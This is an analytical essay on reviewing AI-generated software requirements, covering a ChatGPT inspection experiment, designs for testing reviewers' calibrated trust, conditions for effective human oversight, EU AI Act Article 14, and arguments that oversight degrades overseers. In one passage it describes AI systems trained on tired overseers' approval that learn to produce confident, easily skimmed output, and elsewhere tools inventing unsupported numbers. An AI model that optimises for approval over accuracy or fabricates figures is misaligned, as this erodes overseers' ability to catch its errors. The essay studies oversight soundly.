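*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model helps people find faults in requirements. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence inspected requirements for two video games. The Arkanoid document had 40 requirements, 21 of them with a requirements smell, and the Snake document had 39, with 19 smells. The nine types of smell included vague pronouns, subjective language and contradictory numbers.

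One researcher planted additional smells in existing documents. Two others inspected the documents independently, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed on a reference answer for every requirement. The students had a lesson on inspection and writing prompts, and a sheet of definitions and examples.

The experiment had a crossover design, so every participant worked under both conditions. In the first session, 17 students inspected the Arkanoid document unaided while the other 17 used ChatGPT, with models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. A week later, the groups swapped conditions and inspected the Snake document. There was no time limit.

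Students took about as long with ChatGPT as without it, but their F1 scores for detecting requirements smells were about 8 per cent lower on average. They were equally good at judging whether the smells they found were harmful. The researchers suggest that students may have relied on the model for part of the inspection instead of reading the requirements closely themselves, but this is a guess because the study didn't measure how closely anyone read.

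The 95 per cent credible interval for detection with ChatGPT overlaps the interval for detection without it. According to the statistical model, each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially when the same people worked under both conditions, but the article doesn't report an interval for the difference itself. The result is better evidence that ChatGPT failed to help these students than that it harmed them.

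The researchers also report that students who began with ChatGPT learned less. Scores rose by about 12 per cent between sessions for the group that began unaided. For the group that began with ChatGPT, the researchers give the gain as about 7 per cent in the detailed results and 6 per cent in the summary, where they say the learning effect fell by half.

This finding is weaker than it looks. The group that began unaided used ChatGPT in its second session, so if ChatGPT lowers scores, that group's raw gain should have been smaller than the other group's. The reported gains must therefore be estimates that the researchers adjusted statistically to remove ChatGPT's effect. But the four average scores, one for each group in each session, can't by themselves separate that effect from a difference in how much the two groups learned, so the estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions.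 The general improvement is also uncertain, because everyone had the Snake document in the second session and it may have been easier.

The students were novices who used AI to help them judge text written by people, whereas an analyst who reviews generated requirements is judging text written by AI. The experiment is closer to her situation if she also asks a chatbot to check the drafts. Experienced analysts might use the chatbot's comments more selectively than the students did.

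The task also tested only the easier part of the skill premise. The triage requirement has no vague pronoun, subjective language or contradictory number, so a student who found every smell in a document would still miss the invented 60-second limit.

### A claim about reduced workload

Levy and colleagues are more optimistic about AI in requirements reviews. They write that a language model could check drafts before people do, which would reduce early review effort and relieve bottlenecks. Their study compared the verdicts of three older models with answers engineers gave separately in a survey. But it didn't measure time or workload, and no engineer worked with the tool.

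They report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the individual engineers' answers 85 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-4 and 48 per cent for Llama 3. The 85 per cent doesn't fit their counts. A model that gives one verdict per requirement can't match every answer when the engineers disagree, so even a model that always sided with the majority would have matched only about 69 per cent of the answers.

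The figure may instead be the tool's rate of agreement with the engineers' consensus, since 17 of 20 is 85 per cent. If so, it is less impressive than it sounds, because the consensus was "not good" for 18 of the 20 requirements. A tool that rated every requirement "not good" would have scored 90 per cent without saving anyone any work.

Levy and colleagues also left correctness out of the quality criteria, because judging it requires domain knowledge that the models lacked. That choice is reasonable, but it excludes the main fault in the triage requirement. In their proposed workflow, the model checks wording first, which at least lets engineers concentrate on whether each requirement is necessary and feasible, where their knowledge is needed.

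Broccia and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite order. They advise companies to consider using language models only after the first search for defects, particularly when the inspectors are novices. Their experiment didn't test that order either, because students could consult ChatGPT throughout. A trial that compared the two orders and recorded reviewers' time would be more informative than either study.

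### A test that could show calibration

To find out whether human validation calibrates trust, researchers need to know which requirements are wrong, control how often the tool errs, and watch what reviewers do. Published studies have done parts of this. Broccia and colleagues, for example, planted known faults but didn't vary ChatGPT's reliability or measure whether students' trust changed with it.

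Stakeholders should decide what the correct requirements are before they see any drafts. In the hospital, nurses and physicians would first agree on what they need and which questions are still open, so that a fluent draft couldn't influence their answers. Requirements they disagree on should form a separate category, and the right response to those is to refer them back.

Researchers would then plant defects that resemble the tool's own mistakes, such as an invented number, a changed recipient or a wish nobody expressed. They would also delete some requirements that the meeting notes support. They would need to check the planted defects before using them. When Korn and colleagues had a model insert smells into 33 requirements, 30 had some smell according to the final human labels, but only 20 had the intended one.

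Next, the researchers would change the tool's reliability without telling the reviewers. One batch might have 10 per cent defective requirements and another 40 per cent. The tool should get worse for some reviewers and better for others, because reviewers might accept more requirements as they tire, regardless of the tool's reliability.

People may accept fewer requirements from a worse tool even if their trust doesn't change, so a lower acceptance rate isn't enough to show that their trust is calibrated. The table below compares two hypothetical reviewers who both accept 95 per cent of sound requirements.

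| | 10% of the batch defective | 40% of the batch defective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits: share of defects accepted | 70% | 70% |
| Fixed habits: share of all requirements accepted | 92.5% | 85% |
| Trust that follows reliability: share of defects accepted | 70% | 40% |
| Trust that follows reliability: share of all requirements accepted | 92.5% | 73% |

A reviewer with fixed habits accepts fewer requirements from a worse batch only because it contains more defects for her to find. A reviewer who adjusts her trust to the quality of the batch reads the worse one more carefully and catches a larger share of its defects. Researchers should therefore measure the share of defective requirements that reviewers accept, how long they spend reviewing, and how often they open the source. They should also check that reviewers still accept sound requirements, since someone who starts rejecting everything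 has become more suspicious but no better at telling sound requirements from defective ones.

Before each batch, reviewers could also estimate how many of the next 20 requirements will be sound. Unlike ratings on a five-point trust scale, these estimates could be compared directly with the tool's true reliability. If the estimates fell when the tool became less reliable but reviewers didn't check more carefully, they would have noticed the decline without acting on it.

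An experiment could test whether reviewers need feedback to calibrate their trust. Half of them would learn after each batch which of their decisions were wrong, while the rest would find out only at the end. If only the first group adjusted its trust, review alone would not be enough for calibration.

To distinguish accepting 70 per cent of defects from accepting 40 per cent, the test needs about 42 independent decisions on defects in each condition, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, but a few dozen analysts reviewing several planted defects each could probably supply it. Recruiting working analysts, and stakeholders with time to establish which requirements are correct, would be harder.

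A hospital could also test its reviewers on a small scale as part of its ordinary work. Someone would plant five known defects in each list of generated requirements and tell the reviewers which ones they had missed the same day, instead of months later. That person would have to keep a careful record of the planted defects and remove them all before the programmers saw the list. Reviewers who knew about the practice would probably read more carefully than usual, which would improve the review but make it a poor measure of how many defects they normally catch.

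## Human oversight, accountability and the law

Human oversight is the continuing ability to understand, question, override and answer for what an AI tool produces. Validating individual requirements contributes to oversight, but a team can do a great deal of validation with very little oversight. For example, a hospital reviewer who catches every defect planted in a list of requirements has validated it well, but she may have no say in whether the hospital should use the tool that generated it.

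### Validating a requirement and overseeing the tool

Suppose three analysts each review 20 generated requirements for the triage project, and each corrects two numbers that the meeting notes don't support. Two errors in 20 don't seem alarming, so they do nothing more. Someone who looked at all 60 requirements together might notice that all six invented numbers came from passages where the notes were vague. If the analysts catch about 60 per cent of such defects, she could also estimate that there were originally ten and that four remain in the specification.

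She could then stop the team from using the tool on sketchy notes, have a nurse confirm every number, or return to writing requirements by hand. An analyst who can only accept, edit or reject a draft can't do any of this.

"Oversight" can also refer to two different systems, the generator and the product it helps to specify.

| | The requirements generator | The triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees it | Analysts and their managers | Nurses and physicians |
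| When | While the team writes the specification | While the ward uses the software |
| Typical failure | It invents an alarm threshold | It ranks a very sick patient too low |
| How a person intervenes | Rejects the draft or stops using the tool | Overrides the ranking or stops the software |

TERE4AI's sample requirement for a stop button would let staff interrupt the triage software, but it wouldn't help an analyst question the draft requirements. A generator could write flawless oversight requirements for a product even if nobody oversaw the generator itself. Requirements that cover the AI Act's oversight rules are therefore no evidence for Siqueira de Cerqueira's claim that users keep oversight of the generator.

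### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight is mainly for reducing risk. They argue that it is effective if and only if the person overseeing has the four things needed to reliably avert a risk: causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (she knows about the risk and the action), self-control (she can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to). The lead analyst who signs off the triage specification could lack any of these.

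Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The lead analyst has it if nobody builds anything until she signs and her corrections remain when someone regenerates the document. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to change something, from options that are real but unattractive. Refusing to sign may be a pseudo-option if the programmers started work from the draft last week. If refusing would delay the release by a month, it is a real option, but she will feel pressure not to use it.

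Epistemic access requires the human overseer to know enough about the situation to act well, though her knowledge need not be perfect. She has to know that the oxygen threshold of 90 per cent has no source, and who could say whether it is right for patients with lung disease, but she doesn't need to know the right threshold herself.

Self-control means she can choose an action and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the job may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading 300 requirements at two minutes each takes ten hours. If she signs the list on the afternoon it arrives, she can't have read it with that much care.

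An overseer's intentions may not fit the role if she has another job that conflicts with it. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the hiring software. A lead analyst who is also responsible for the release date has a similar conflict. Making her explain her decisions may help, but if she has to file a report only when she rejects a requirement, she may accept some she doubts. The compliance tool that Das and colleagues built avoids this problem by prompting the expert for a reason whatever the decision.

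These conditions are useful as a checklist, but they come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. They also describe a single overseer, whereas in a hospital different people often meet different conditions. The nurse knows that the threshold is wrong but can't block the specification, and the analyst who can block it is unaware of the error. Neither can oversee the threshold effectively alone, so the hospital might need both of them to sign the specification.

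### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the July 2026 amendments. Providers, who develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

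- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically on its output or to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The first point comes closest to calibrated trust, because people who understand a system's limits have a basis for judging how much to trust it. The second covers automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good output. It also requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. A nurse who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong ranking at the end of a night shift. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as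 causes of the bias. The hospital, for instance, decides how many patients each nurse has to watch. Article 26 does require deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

How to test compliance is still an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the triage software has a stop button and that the training slides mention automation bias. Measuring appropriate reliance would take an experiment, in which researchers might show nurses some wrong rankings and count how many the nurses override.

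Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under product-safety law. A system put on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that bought an AI triage system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

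### Whether a requirements generator is high-risk

A requirements generator would not normally count as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk if its use is listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Drafting software requirements is not a listed use, even when the software is for one of these areas.

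The other route is through product-safety law. As the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains, the AI system must be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body. The generator isn't a component of the triage system, which runs without it once the specification is finished. So although a generator's mistake could endanger patients, the generator doesn't meet the amended definition of a safety component, which includes components whose failure endangers health.

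The law therefore requires much more oversight of the triage system than of the tool that wrote its requirements. Two other duties narrow this gap. The provider of a high-risk triage system must manage its risks and quality, whether or not AI drafted the requirements. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers all AI systems, including the generator. Since July 2026, it has required providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could help meet this duty by teaching analysts how drafting tools produce made-up numbers.

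### When review legitimises a flawed tool

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, made an influential case against mandatory human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policy documents and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing or dropping the tool. They also let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm, since a person approved the result.

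Green wrote about government algorithms, but the same thing could happen with requirements. Suppose the alarm threshold of 90 per cent causes far too many alarms on the ward. The vendor's terms require users to check the output, and the log shows that the lead analyst submitted it. According to Sterz and colleagues, she is morally responsible for a risk only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If she had 300 requirements, one afternoon and no sources, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged the review that way. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a legal test, and her employer might well assign responsibility differently.

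Reviewers who have no real choice may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An analyst who has to sign off on whatever requirements the AI generates could be blamed for a decision she didn't feel was hers.

The case for imperfect review is that it stops some errors. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did catch automated systems' mistakes, and they advise against dismissing oversight because it often fails. Even reviewer A from the earlier example, who let through 14 of 20 defective requirements and rejected 4 sound ones, did better than no review if a defect does more than two-thirds as much harm as a wrongly rejected requirement. (This ignores the cost of her time.)

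Green's objection still holds despite this argument, because the promise of human review can affect whether the hospital adopts the tool at all. Suppose that analysts working by hand would leave 8 defects in a comparable list, and that the hospital would have kept the manual process if it could not have promised human review. With the tool and reviewer A, 14 defects get through, which is fewer than the 20 with the tool alone but more than the 8 with the manual process. The reviewer would have to catch 12 of the 20 to match the manual process.

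Whether weak review is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Green proposes requiring institutions to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. The hospital could do this by planting defects in trial lists before anyone relies on the lead analyst's signature.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Even a reviewer who passes that trial may get worse at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper with no experiment of its own, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, have fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem themselves, so they gradually lose the skills they need when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this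 problem as an irony of automation in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the systems may get better at producing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review even less careful.

The evidence they cite is suggestive but indirect. It includes programmers' own accounts of losing focus and a study, which they call initial evidence, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In another study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. That is overreliance, but it doesn't show that the developers had lost a skill. The closest result on requirements is an uncertain finding by Broccia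 and colleagues that students who began with ChatGPT learned less.

The argument also applies less well to drafting tools than to agents that edit files or spend money. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. A generated requirement is more like a search result, because someone can check it before anyone acts on it.

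An analyst who interviews nurses learns how the ward runs, including things that never reach the notes. If she only reviews AI-generated drafts, she may never learn these things, and without that knowledge she is less likely to question a threshold that looks reasonable.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Several of them would suit a requirements team.

| Remedy | What a requirements team could do | Evidence |
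|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | List the numbers in the notes before opening the draft | Mixed: forcing designs reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but judging first did not help physicians |
| Insert known errors | Plant defects, and give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them | Directly measures misses; no results yet on whether the break helps requirements reviewers |
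| Practise without AI | Interview nurses and write one feature by hand each month | Plausible from research on loss of skill; no results for requirements |
| Separate roles | Have someone sign who doesn't benefit from an early release | Rests on reasoning about incentives |
| Monitor behaviour | Track whether reviewers approve as much in less time | Ambiguous |

A reviewer who speeds up may be getting careless, or she may have learned where the tool's mistakes usually are. Similarly, reviewers may disagree with the tool less often because they have become careless or because the tool has improved. Planting errors for reviewers to find would help to tell these cases apart.

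Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. The employment area of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, so an AI feature that scored reviewers might be high-risk even though the drafting tool was not.

Planted errors, breaks and separate roles can still work after a reviewer's attention has slipped because, unlike asking her to think harder, they don't depend on her judgement at that moment.

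### Where practitioners draw the line

Practitioners say they would keep the most consequential work for people. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Defining AI Roles in Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*, Li and Ren (2026) interviewed six software engineering practitioners and then collected 67 survey responses. They asked about four arrangements, ranging from people working alone to AI working alone. Respondents found AI assistance most useful. AI working alone was rare, and they considered it the riskiest arrangement.

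Practitioners were most willing to let AI summarise, extract and organise material. They wanted people to take the lead in talking to stakeholders, interpreting unstated needs, setting priorities and weighing trade-offs, and to remain accountable. They trusted AI more when its output was easy to verify and little depended on it, and less when the work involved contextual judgement, sensitive information or consequential decisions.

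This is a sensible policy for reliance, but as a description of trust it combines the chance of a defect with the loss it would cause, which the checking rule treats separately. Respondents who said they trusted AI less with consequential decisions may have meant only that they would check more.

Some of the tasks they would hand over, such as extraction, are also less safe than they sound. The tool that Sivakumar and colleagues tried on interviews extracted some false stories. A reviewer can look up the passage behind each draft, but that won't reveal a need that the tool missed.

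In another Chalmers thesis, *Designing AI-Assisted Writing Interfaces for Requirements Engineering*, Davidsson and Öljemark (2026) worked with the carmaker Geely's European technology company on a writing aid for its requirements software. From interviews and usability tests, they identified control, trust, flexibility and efficiency as the main factors in usability, and discuss the need to balance trust against over-reliance. In their prototype, the automatic analysis stays off until the engineer has begun to describe the requirement. The engineer then compares any suggestion with the original before applying it. This keeps people writing, which could preserve some of the skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear will be lost. But the thesis was about usability at one company, and people can find a tool easy to use without noticing when its suggestions are wrong.

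Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) also advise caution in *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering*, but the paper is a literature review with no sample of practitioners. They warn that relying on AI to link requirements to code could lead people to make fewer manual checks. In their hypothetical example, a tool links a data encryption requirement to unrelated logging functions. The example is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often teams miss such errors.

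These findings do not show that practitioners' behaviour is calibrated. Li and Ren used descriptive statistics and did not draw a random sample, so their results describe only the people who answered. More importantly, a survey records what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. An analyst may intend to check every threshold but approve 40 of them unchecked before a deadline. Researchers could look for this gap by comparing the same people's survey answers with how often they open the meeting notes and how many planted defects they catch.

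Even if the behaviour matched the answers, the caution might be excessive. If a newer model were better than a hurried analyst at finding unstated needs in a transcript, a team that left this work entirely to people would be relying on the model too little.
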